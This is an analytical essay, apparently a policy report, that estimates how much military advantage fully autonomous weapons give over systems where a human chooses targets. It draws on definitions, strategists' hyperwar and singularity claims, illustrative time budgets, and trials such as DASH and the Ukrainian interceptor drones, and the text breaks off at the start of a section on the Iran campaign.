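# How Much Military Advantage Full Autonomy Confers

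## What full autonomy means and what to compare it with

An autonomous weapon picks out and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Armed forces have owned simple ones for decades. Cheap drones and better image-recognition software now make it practical to build many more, for many more kinds of target. Some strategists argue that a force that lets machines choose and attack targets without human approval will be decisively faster than one that keeps a person in the decision. Others want states to promise that a human will always decide. How much a state gives up by making that promise depends on how big the military advantage is. Estimating that advantage requires knowing exactly what the machine does alone and which rival system it has to beat.

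### The kill chain and the person in it

Military planners describe an attack as a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The usual American version has six steps. First, a sensor or scout finds a possible target, such as a warm shape at the edge of a wood. The force then fixes it, which means working out exactly where it is and, as far as possible, what it is. Next, the force tracks it to keep the location current if it moves. In the fourth step, called "target", someone checks who else is nearby and what the rules allow, decides whether to attack, and picks a weapon. The weapon then engages, meaning that it travels to the target and strikes. Finally, someone assesses whether the strike worked or whether the force should attack again.

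Software can do any of these steps. Full autonomy concerns the fourth, and people usually describe who does it by where the human stands relative to a "loop".

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each target before the weapon attacks it. For example, a soldier using the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, locks its seeker on to a tank and fires, after which the missile steers itself and the soldier can take cover. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. A sailor can still stop it firing. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the target or stands ready to intervene. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which its crew launches towards an area,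 where it circles until it detects the emissions of an air-defence radar and dives on the source. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but not the specific radar.

Full autonomy means that a weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Harpy plainly qualifies. Strictly, so does a Phalanx in automatic mode, since the sailor has to act only to stop it. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people constantly confuse the terms for degrees of human control. According to Tan, "in the loop" roughly matches what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, and "on the loop" comes closest to its category of operator-supervised weapons. The overlap between supervised and fully autonomous weapons matters for the estimate because a supervised weapon gets only part of the benefit. It saves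 the time a person would take to approve an attack, but it still needs the person and, unless that person is close by, a working radio link.

### The American definition

No definition of an autonomous weapon system is universally accepted. The most cited, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

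A "specific group" can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. An officer who sends a drone against a particular column has chosen the target, while one who sends it to hit any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres has left that choice to the drone. The same drone with the same software could fly both missions. Homing missiles that lock on only after launch are a borderline case. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if their crews rely on tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets they selected. Whether a weapon is fully autonomous therefore depends partly on how people use it and can't be determined from the hardware alone.

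The directive neither bans full autonomy nor requires a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The policy requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could presumably exercise when planning and launching the mission. Most fully autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, though the Deputy Secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from the senior review, provided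 they target objects and not people.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted that week. No new version had appeared publicly by the start of December, and Lundgren and Wood (2026) were still quoting the 2023 wording in November in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Senate Armed Services Committee has put the phrase about appropriate human judgement into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Outsiders have little idea how much these rules restrict weapons in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise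 autonomous weapons policy* (2026) observed that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, so there is no public count of the fully autonomous weapons it has approved.

### Why definitions differ

Part of the answer is innocent. A test engineer and a treaty drafter need different things from a definition, and Lundgren and Wood argue that it makes more sense to build one for each purpose than to hunt for the true one. They contrast a "standard" view, which the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share, with a much narrower "demanding" view that lies behind many of the arguments against such weapons. The standard view has an odd consequence. It takes in missile interceptors, missiles that home on radars, and even landmines. (The Pentagon sidesteps the last by leaving mines out of its directive.)

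The remaining differences between definitions are political. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let the government declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition looks designed to permit that declaration, which seems right. Britain has since loosened it. China did something similar in 2018, when it backed a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them by criteria that Hepworth and colleagues call technologically and logically implausible, so the ban would not restrict any weapon that could actually be built.

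The 2012 version of the American directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. In 2026 a United Nations expert group settled on wording close to the American directive's, adding that the weapon can attack in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this still covers almost everything, since even falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone.

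The estimated advantage depends on which definition of full autonomy is used. Under Britain's old definition, the advantage lies in the future and nobody can measure it. The American definition includes some weapons that have been in service for decades, mostly in jobs such as shooting down missiles. It is more useful here because its test is fairly concrete, which is whether a person picked the target.

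### Autonomy belongs to functions

A drone can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. Hepworth and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum across separate functions, such as moving, sensing, identifying targets and engaging them. In a weapon that the Department of Defense calls semi-autonomous, software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon over the last stretch, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

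An attack can be almost entirely automatic even when a human chooses the target. For example, a drone might take off by itself, navigate without satellites, search a valley and draw boxes around six vehicles on an operator's screen. The operator then taps one to mark it for attack, a step called target designation. If jamming then breaks the radio contact (link loss), the software that steers the weapon over the last stretch (terminal guidance) still carries the drone to the vehicle, as it already does on some Ukrainian drones. The timing of link loss matters a lot. The human-choice system loses very little if the link breaks after designation, but if it breaks before, the drone has to wait or go home, while a fully autonomous one could carry on.

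Some systems fall between full autonomy and human choice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, whatever drone or missile delivers the explosive. If an officer approves a machine-made list of targets at one every few seconds, a person is formally in the loop but exercises little judgement. This makes the comparison awkward, because faster approval leaves less time for full autonomy to save, and the human-choice system is quick partly because it has given up the judgement that made it worth having. A fair comparison needs a person with enough time and information to reject a target.

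### Marginal advantage

The quantity to estimate is the marginal advantage, which is what full autonomy adds over the best available system in which a human chooses the target. The most common mistake is to compare a fully autonomous drone with an old remotely piloted one and attribute the whole difference to removing the human. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for a strike on a lorry.

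| Step | Old remote control | Automated, human chooses the target | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the video and locating the lorry | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Choosing and approving the target | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flying there and striking | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking the result | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 5 |

Full autonomy is fifteen minutes faster than old remote control but only one minute faster than the system in the middle column, which also automates the search, the flight and the damage check. Automating those three steps saves the other fourteen minutes.

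The same correction applies to savings in personnel. If each drone used to need its own pilot, and software now does the flying so that one person can choose targets for ten drones, automated flight has already cut the number of people needed from ten to one. Full autonomy could save only the one person who remains.

One minute can still be significant, though. It was a twentieth of the old chain but is a sixth of the automated one. If engineers cut all the other steps to ten seconds in total, the human's minute would make up about 86 per cent of what remained. So automating everything else shrinks the naive figure but also makes the person the slowest part, which is probably the best reason to take the strategists' claim seriously. Whether the minute matters then depends on what the enemy can do in that time. The delay makes no difference if the target is a parked lorry, but a missile one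 minute away from a ship will reach it by the time the human has decided.

The size of the gain matters because it affects whether states will make and keep human-control commitments, which are promises, by treaty or by policy, that humans will decide on attacks. The more full autonomy adds, the more a state gives up by keeping its commitment, and the more reason it has to fear that a rival is secretly cheating. The temptation, meaning the net gain a state expects from breaking the commitment while others keep it, grows with the marginal advantage. Inflated estimates can therefore prevent agreement, since a government that believes the gain is fifteen minutes may refuse a commitment it would readily accept if it believed the gain was one minute. The treaty talks in Geneva face this problem whatever wording the diplomats choose.

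### The estimate as a sum

Written out plainly, the estimate looks like this:

Net marginal advantage = (time saved + attacks rescued from link loss + operators freed) − (errors + countermeasures + disuse + escalation)

Each term counts only the difference from the human-choice system. Human operators also hit the wrong things, so "errors" covers only the extra mistakes that a person choosing the target would have prevented. "Countermeasures" is the advantage the enemy takes back by copying the weapon or by using decoys and other tricks that work better against a machine than against a person. "Disuse" is the gain lost when commanders don't trust the weapon and leave it switched off. "Escalation" is the added risk that machines reacting to one another start or widen a war nobody wanted.

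These terms have different units, but most can reasonably be expressed as the number of valid targets that a force can destroy in a given period with the same money and people. Escalation is harder to convert and needs a separate estimate, the probability of the bad outcome times the harm. Even a small probability of a very large war could outweigh all the other terms. Some of the terms also overlap. An attack that was possible only because the drone needed no link should not also count as time saved, and if a commander leaves the weapon off half the time, both the gains and the errors fall by roughly half.

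## The claims of a decisive advantage

Nearly all strategists who expect full autonomy to confer a very large advantage argue from speed. They say that the faster of two roughly equal forces wins. American and Chinese writers have made this case since about 2016 under the names "hyperwar" and "battlefield singularity", though most of them promise a smaller advantage than those slogans suggest.

### The argument from the decision loop

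Both ideas rely on a model of combat by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle in which each side observes the situation, orients itself by working out what the situation means, decides what to do, and acts. Soldiers call this the OODA loop, after the initials. It resembles the kill chain but covers any military decision, from a pilot's turn to a general's order to retreat.

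Every action changes the situation, so the enemy has to observe and orient again. If one side completes its cycle in two minutes and the other needs five, the slower side keeps acting on an outdated picture. It shells a position that the other side has already left, and while it works out what went wrong, the next attack arrives from somewhere else. The gap can widen, because a confused force takes longer to orient. Software has already sped up observing and orienting. If a person still has to decide, that person limits how fast the cycle can run, and the side that removes the person gets the shorter cycle.

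The logic holds up, but speed often matters only up to a threshold. Suppose a rocket launcher fires and then drives off after four minutes. A force that needs five minutes to strike will always hit empty ground. Getting down to three minutes makes all the difference, while going from three to two adds very little against that launcher. Removing the person is therefore worth a lot when it carries a force across a threshold like this one, and not much otherwise. (The enemy can also move the threshold by driving off sooner.)

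The argument also leaves out the quality of the quick decisions. In May 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how America would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" decided faster, "even if they're bad" (quoted in a briefing by Scharre, 2018). Faster but worse decisions give an advantage only if mistakes do little harm, as a hypothetical example shows. A machine attacks ten objects an hour, half of them real targets, while a system with a human choosing the targets attacks four and is right nine times in ten. The machine destroys 5 real targets an hour and the human-choice system averages 3.6. But if each wrong attack does as much harm as a correct one does good, the machine's net gain is zero and the human-choice system's is 3.2.

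Work himself expected people and machines together to beat machines alone. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, worried that this was too optimistic. According to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), he warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its adversaries let their robots fire without it. Roughly the same debate continues ten years later.

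### Hyperwar

In July 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, published the article *On Hyperwar* in the US Naval Institute's magazine. They gave the old word "hyperwar" a new meaning. The American Security Project quotes their definition, a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the loop. The time between seeing something and responding to it then shrinks to almost nothing.

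Husain and Allen, in *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, add a second element called concurrency, in which people give broad instructions and machines make thousands of individual decisions at the same time. This is probably the stronger half of the idea. If three hundred targets appear at once, a person who needs ten seconds to approve each one will take fifty minutes to get through them. But fifty people could do it in one minute, so concurrency is partly a question of staffing.

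Husain was more careful when a reporter questioned him for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He said that hyperwar was about shrinking the OODA cycle "to nothingness". Too much human control would make America suffer at the hands of enemies with tighter loops, he said, but too little, too soon, would put safety at risk. He said that people would still choose whether to start a war, and that even pulling the trigger might need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future", particularly in peacetime and low-intensity conflict. This implies that he expects human control to become a handicap in big, fast wars.

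Much of the advantage Husain describes comes from automating tasks other than choosing targets. An old fighter jet without a cockpit is no longer limited by what a pilot's body can withstand, and a software pilot never tires and needs no expensive training. Both gains would remain if a person on the ground still chose the targets, so they don't count towards the marginal advantage of full autonomy. Husain was also running a company in the business he was recommending, which is a reason for some caution.

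Allen and Husain have stuck with the idea. In 2018 they argued in the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* that the speed of hyperwar and the spread of autonomous weapons would make the number of soldiers less critical and give small countries more influence. Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, still expected automation to collapse the loop and "eventually" minimise human control over most decisions. Allen discussed hyperwar again in 2026 in *Retired 4-star General John Allen on Iran, AI hyperwar, and Taiwan's future*, an episode of the podcast Summation. The original article made its case through imagined scenes and comparisons with cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg. These help a reader picture such a war but can't establish how large the gain would be.

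### The battlefield singularity

A battlefield singularity is a predicted point at which combat moves too fast for human thought to keep up. English-speaking strategists know the phrase largely from *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese-language sources for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kania attributed the prediction to "certain" thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. All the endnotes for the prediction lead to one article, which Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published on a Chinese military website on 18 March 2016.

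That was three days after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, finished beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. Kania reports that the match captured the PLA's imagination and led to high-level seminars, and observes that the PLA's thinking about military AI drew on a game more than on any war. Go is a poor model of combat because both players can see the whole board and the rules don't change during play.

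According to Kania, Chen expected AI and closer integration of people with machines to speed up decisions, and each side to raise the tempo to seize the initiative. Eventually commanders would be unable to take part in every decision. They would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority but not taking part in each attack. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people planned, administered and commanded. This already meets the American definition of full autonomy, though it is still some way from a war without human direction.

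Kania judged that the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take humans out of the loop, but was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. PLA commanders like to centralise decisions and dislike delegating to junior officers, so they might also dislike delegating to software. Kania also saw that commanders' distrust of junior officers could instead lead them to favour autonomy, if machines let them bypass those officers. Senior figures also valued combining humans and machines. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, expected a hybrid of the two to be the highest form of future intelligence.

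*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) partly supports the same conclusion with a larger sample, 52 articles that Chinese state, party and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Thirty-four discussed teams of humans and machines, and most of the writers kept humans in command. A minority expected machines to replace people completely because they thought future war would be too fast and complex. But humans in command may have little control over individual targets, since some of these writers would have people set the goals and leave the weapons to carry out the mission. The survey is therefore good evidence that few Chinese writers wanted a war without commanders, but much weaker evidence that they wanted a person to approve each attack.

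Some of the articles also give extreme figures, predicting that AI will cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that most of the articles appeared in newspapers and may not match technical reality. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers less than three centimetres in a millisecond, so if the flight takes minutes, cutting a decision below a tenth of a second gains almost nothing. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found theorists who gave the crucial edge to the side that better combines human creativity with machine calculation. They thought that the American and Chinese programmes might end in parity.

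American and Chinese strategists read each other's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that they are right. Chinese researchers closely tracked the Pentagon's plans for AI and robotics and adopted Boyd's loop, and Americans now cite the Chinese idea of a singularity.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, he described a gradual drift towards the singularity. Automatic missile defences already handle a narrow area of war. Scharre expected that area to widen until thousands of drones fight along an entire front while humans watch like coaches on the sidelines, adjusting the general instructions. He thought this might take several decades.

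Scharre sees strong competitive pressure to remove the human, "at least in certain kinds of scenarios", but he presents the result mainly as a danger. Each side speeds up because the other does, as high-frequency traders did in financial markets, which makes a flash war possible. Such a race could make both forces much faster without making either more likely to win. The first side to remove the human would have an advantage only until the other caught up.

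### Why cheap prediction may make people more valuable

The best theoretical case against these claims comes from the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that AI is no simple substitute for human decisions and that relying on it will make people more important in war. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) had already laid out the reasoning.

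They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond to the four steps of Boyd's loop. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a blurry shape is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, such as how bad it would be to hit an ambulance compared with letting a tank escape. Machine learning makes prediction cheap. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, and their example is that cheaper bread expands the market for butter. Cheap prediction should therefore raise the demand for good data and clear judgement.

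Military history fits the pattern fairly well. Engines and long-range guns automated acting, then digital sensors and networks automated much of observing. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that each time, human work moved to another part of the loop, and headquarters grew as more information came in. They expect AI to automate orienting in the same way. How much of a task machines can take over depends on the data available and on how hard the judgement is.

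| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines do well (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay use autonomous weapons to illustrate the case in their framework where a machine has a clear goal but unreliable information, and so may fire on civilians or friendly troops. Missile defence at sea arguably combines a clear goal with reliable information, because the radar data are good and nearly anything approaching the ship at high speed in wartime is a target. Their theory is therefore consistent with the trust navies already place in automatic weapons, though it predicts trouble when armies use such weapons in towns.

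Their second argument is that a clever opponent will change any problem that AI gets good at solving. It can adopt tactics that the training data never contained, feed the sensors false information, or mix its forces with things that nobody wants to hit. It can also undermine the other side's judgement by stirring up disputes within an alliance or at home about what the machines are doing. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make wars longer and less decisive. Lindsay (2023) adds that complexity and uncertainty have tended to frustrate ambitious military automation since the Cold War.

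This is a serious objection to hyperwar, but it doesn't show that a human must approve each target. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one act of judgement can cover many cases if people can define the conditions for an action in advance. A commander who launches a fully autonomous weapon at any tank inside a certain area is doing that. The judgement is human and perhaps very valuable, but it happens before launch. The two camps disagree about how often a commander can specify beforehand what deserves attack. On a front line with no civilians left, commanders could do so quite often.

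The theory is also dated, because Goldfarb and Lindsay treated machine learning as a tool for statistical prediction and assumed that a machine doesn't understand why its predictions matter. Scharre's interviewer pointed out that language models now seem able to take in context and the stakes of a decision, and developers can train them to be cautious. That weakens the claim that machines can't handle vague instructions, but it has much less effect on the argument about the enemy, who can study a language model and set traps for it too.

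### Four statements to test

"Decisive advantage" is too vague to test unless it is split into four claims: human approval is the slowest step, removing it changes who wins, the lead lasts, and the side that keeps human approval cannot compensate. All four must be true for the advantage to be decisive. If some are false, full autonomy could still be useful in particular fights.

Time-stamped records of attacks could settle whether approval is the slowest step, provided that the force has already automated the rest of the kill chain. The claim that it is the slowest would be stronger if targets regularly queued for approval while armed drones circled overhead, and weaker if searching and flying took most of the time or approval took only a second or two. A long wait for a distant headquarters would prove little, because the force could let someone closer and more junior decide.

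The best test of whether removing human approval changes who wins would be to run trials with the same drones, sensors, software and opponents, and switch the approval step on and off at random. The strategists are right if the force wins battles without approval that it would otherwise lose, but not if it only wins the same battles a little sooner. Reports from real wars seldom allow this comparison because units that receive autonomous drones tend to get newer equipment and better operators too. Wargames can't settle the question either if their designers write in a rule that the faster side strikes first, because the rule assumes the advantage the game is supposed to test.

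If one country had a lasting lead, its rivals would take years to field comparable weapons and would fail to find a cheap defence in the meantime. Evidence against such a lead would include rivals copying the weapons within months, or decoys that fool the machine but not a person. The hyperwar writers somewhat weaken the case for a decisive lead. If software pilots need little money or training, as Husain told C4ISRNET, then a rival can have them too, and a technology that lets small countries catch up seems more likely to narrow the gap between militaries.

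The last statement, that the side with humans cannot compensate, is the easiest to test unfairly. That side should get the same budget and the freedom to adapt. It could hire more people to approve targets, buy sensors that spot the enemy earlier, field more drones, and use automatic missile defence where its human-control commitment allows. The strategists have a strong case if it still loses, but not if it draws level at modest cost. A fair test would also run for weeks, against an enemy free to change its tactics and even cheat. People may be better than machines at noticing such changes, and a one-afternoon exercise against a scripted opponent would not show that advantage.

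## Measuring the time saved by removing the human

An analyst can check whether human approval is the slowest step in an attack by writing a time budget, which lists every step of a mission and how long it takes. The budget below uses invented figures for a drone strike on an artillery gun.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Search the area and spot the gun | 15 |
| Confirm what it is and where it is | 5 |
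| A person approves the attack | 0.5 |
| Assign and launch a drone | 4 |
| Fly 15 km to the gun | 10 |
| Check the result | 3 |
| Total | 37.5 |

The 30-second approval takes up 1.3 per cent of the mission. Searching is the slowest step, and a sensor that halved the search time would save fifteen times as much time as removing the person.

If the drone takes off while an officer is still studying the video, approval may not delay the attack, so removing it would save no time. Averages can also mislead. If nine approvals take ten seconds each and the tenth takes twenty minutes because the officer is asleep, the average is just over two minutes, but adding a night shift would fix the long delay. The machine also needs time to identify a target with enough certainty to attack. If it has to fly closer to recognise a gun that a person would have recognised at once, full autonomy could even be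 slower.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the American computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, then

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Full autonomy cuts approval time to almost nothing, so *k* is very large and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − p). For the strike on the gun, *p* is 0.5/37.5, which gives a speed-up of about 1.014 and makes the whole attack about 1.4 per cent faster.

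Human approval takes up a larger share of the strike time as engineers automate the other steps, but the drone still has to fly to the target. Even if every step except flight and approval took no time, the strike would last ten and a half minutes and approval would be about 5 per cent of it. Approval becomes the main delay only when the weapon is already close. If a drone is circling ten seconds from the gun, the same 30-second approval takes up three-quarters of the remaining time, which would matter if the gun was about to drive under a bridge.

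A ship under attack has far less time. A missile flying at 850 metres a second, which the ship's radar first detects 25 kilometres away, arrives in 29 seconds. An approval that takes ten seconds uses about a third of that. Amdahl's formula is less useful here because a faster response helps the ship only by letting it fire more shots before the missile arrives.

Suppose the ship's interceptors fly as fast as the missile and each has a 70 per cent chance of hitting it. The ship needs four seconds to launch the first and, after a miss, two seconds to launch another. Without human approval, it can make three attempts, which reach the missile about 10.8, 4.6 and 1.4 kilometres from the ship. If a human first takes ten seconds to approve firing, the first two attempts reach the missile at about 6.6 and 2.4 kilometres, and a third would reach it at only 400 metres, too close to be much use. The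 delay raises the chance that the missile gets through from 2.7 per cent to 9 per cent.

Ten seconds makes a large difference here, but the crew could reduce the risk to under 1 per cent by firing two interceptors at a time. That would use about 50 per cent more interceptors than the automatic ship uses when firing one at a time. The automatic ship could also fire in pairs if it had enough interceptors. Alternatively, an aircraft overhead could spot the missile 100 kilometres out, which would give the crew almost two minutes.

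### Missile defence

Navies have for decades used weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot. The Phalanx gun entered service in 1980 and can hit a missile only in roughly its last kilometre and a half. A missile flying at 850 metres a second crosses that distance in under two seconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so the crew has to decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode. Aegis, the American system that connects a warship's radar to its longer-range interceptors, also has automatic modes. Crews set conditions such as speed, height and direction in advance, and the system can fire at anything that meets them. On land, the Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode, and armies have put Phalanx guns on trailers to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells.

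In January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile fired from Yemen came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, US officials told CNN. American ships had usually stopped such missiles at eight miles or more. A typical cruise missile flies slower than sound and takes nearly fifty seconds to cover eight miles, but only about six to cover the last one. A crew can therefore approve long-range shots and let the gun fire automatically in the last mile.

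Missile defence is the clearest case in which removing human approval changes who wins. But Russia and China also have automatic missile-defence guns, so these no longer give anyone much of a lead. A commitment to human control that exempted such defences would preserve this gain.

### Air combat

Fighter pilots also have to react within fractions of a second. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight contest. A program from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds in a simulator. The simulation gave the program perfect information about its opponent's position, which real sensors can't do, and left out jamming, other aircraft and all weapons except guns. The program tended to shoot while flying head-on at its opponent, which human pilots aren't allowed to do in training because of the risk of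 collision.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. AI programs flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including the first dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA did not announce who won the dogfights. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A on every flight and did not have to take over during the dogfights.

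In mid-2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI program from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen fighter in mock long-range combat, including against another real Gripen. The software manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire. In July 2026, Stassis reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the US Air Force had since begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with additional modified F-16s.

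These trials show that software can fly a fighter well, and perhaps better than people. They reveal very little about full autonomy, because each program faced a single opponent that people had already chosen. A pilot could select the enemy aircraft a minute before the fight and leave the rest to the software, so removing that choice would save no time once the fight began. It could save a good deal of time in a larger battle, such as one between two groups of twenty aircraft, where new targets appear every few seconds, but one-on-one trials can't measure that.

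Frank Kendall, who worried in 2016 that America would handicap itself by insisting on human control, later became Air Force secretary. *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) quotes him as saying in July that once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", the AI should do it. His argument is about the quality of the decision and would hold even if the AI saved no time. Supporting it requires evidence about targeting errors, which dogfights do not provide.

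### Interceptor drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia sends in large numbers, allows a more direct comparison. The Ukrainian military began using human-piloted interceptor drones widely in August 2025. SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has since added AI to some of them. They have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November, among thousands of interceptions overall, according to a New York Times report reposted as *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026).

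In a test that the reporter watched, the software spotted a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it on his screen. The pilot flew closer until he could make out its shape, ordered the software to follow it and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was near enough, he pressed a button to order the kill. The AI helped mainly with finding and following the target, and the pilot still decided whether to follow it and whether to destroy it.

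Those two decisions probably take very little time. A standard Shahed flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, or 50 metres a second. If the pilot takes two seconds to give each order, the Shahed travels 200 metres in those four seconds. Four seconds is about 1.3 per cent of a five-minute interception, the same share as in the strike on the gun.

Another Ukrainian company, MaXon, has automated 95 per cent of the interception process, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister. An operator still selects the target and authorises the attack, and the interceptor does the rest. If the 95 per cent refers to time, automating the remainder could shorten an interception by only about 5 per cent. SkyFall is also testing interceptors that launch by themselves when radar detects an attack. That could save more time, but a pilot could still choose the target while the interceptor was on its way.

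The raw counts don't show which kind of interceptor works better, since the AI version is newer and much rarer.

### The DASH planning experiments

In a large air campaign, staff decide which aircraft, weapons and supporting sensors to send against each target. The US Air Force has tested how much AI speeds this up in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams, mostly from private companies, get two weeks to build a tool for one part of the job. Military staff then work through simulated problems with and without it. In May 2026 a larger experiment, MASH, combined several tools.

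| Experiment | People alone | With AI | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some AI plans would not have worked |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute | 97% viable for the best AI tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No error rate published |

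Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, the source of the DASH 2 figures. The article calculates that the AI was 400 times faster, measured in plans per second, but the wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the experiments, said the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster than people, with similar error rates. It isn't clear why the two accounts differ so much.

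Someone also has to check the plans. Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. If a planner needs one minute to check each of ten plans, the whole job takes just over ten minutes, compared with 16 for people working alone. That reduces the speed-up from 400 to 1.6. Checking only the best two plans would raise it to about 7.5. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, so ranking solutions well matters more than producing them quickly.

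DASH 3 is the most favourable to the machines. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official Air Force account, gives the 97 and 48 per cent figures. If they held up in war, a planner who overruled the software might do more harm than good, which is a real argument for removing the person. But the comparison favours the AI because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH 2, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

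The MASH result is less spectacular but probably more useful, because it covers people and software working together. It comes from one captain's account in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, and his team had already practised for a week. At five or six tasks an hour, each takes roughly ten minutes. If each included a 30-second approval, the approval's share of the task time would have risen from about 1 per cent to 5 per cent. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a further DASH experiment in July 2026 also sped up the kill chain, but the article gives no times or error rates.

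People made the final decisions in these experiments, so the time saved belongs to the human-choice system.

### The tempo of the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and Israel struck more than 750 others, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The Americans relied on the Maven Smart System, software built largely by Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map and marks possible targets with a box. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft and weapons available to strike it, and order the attack.

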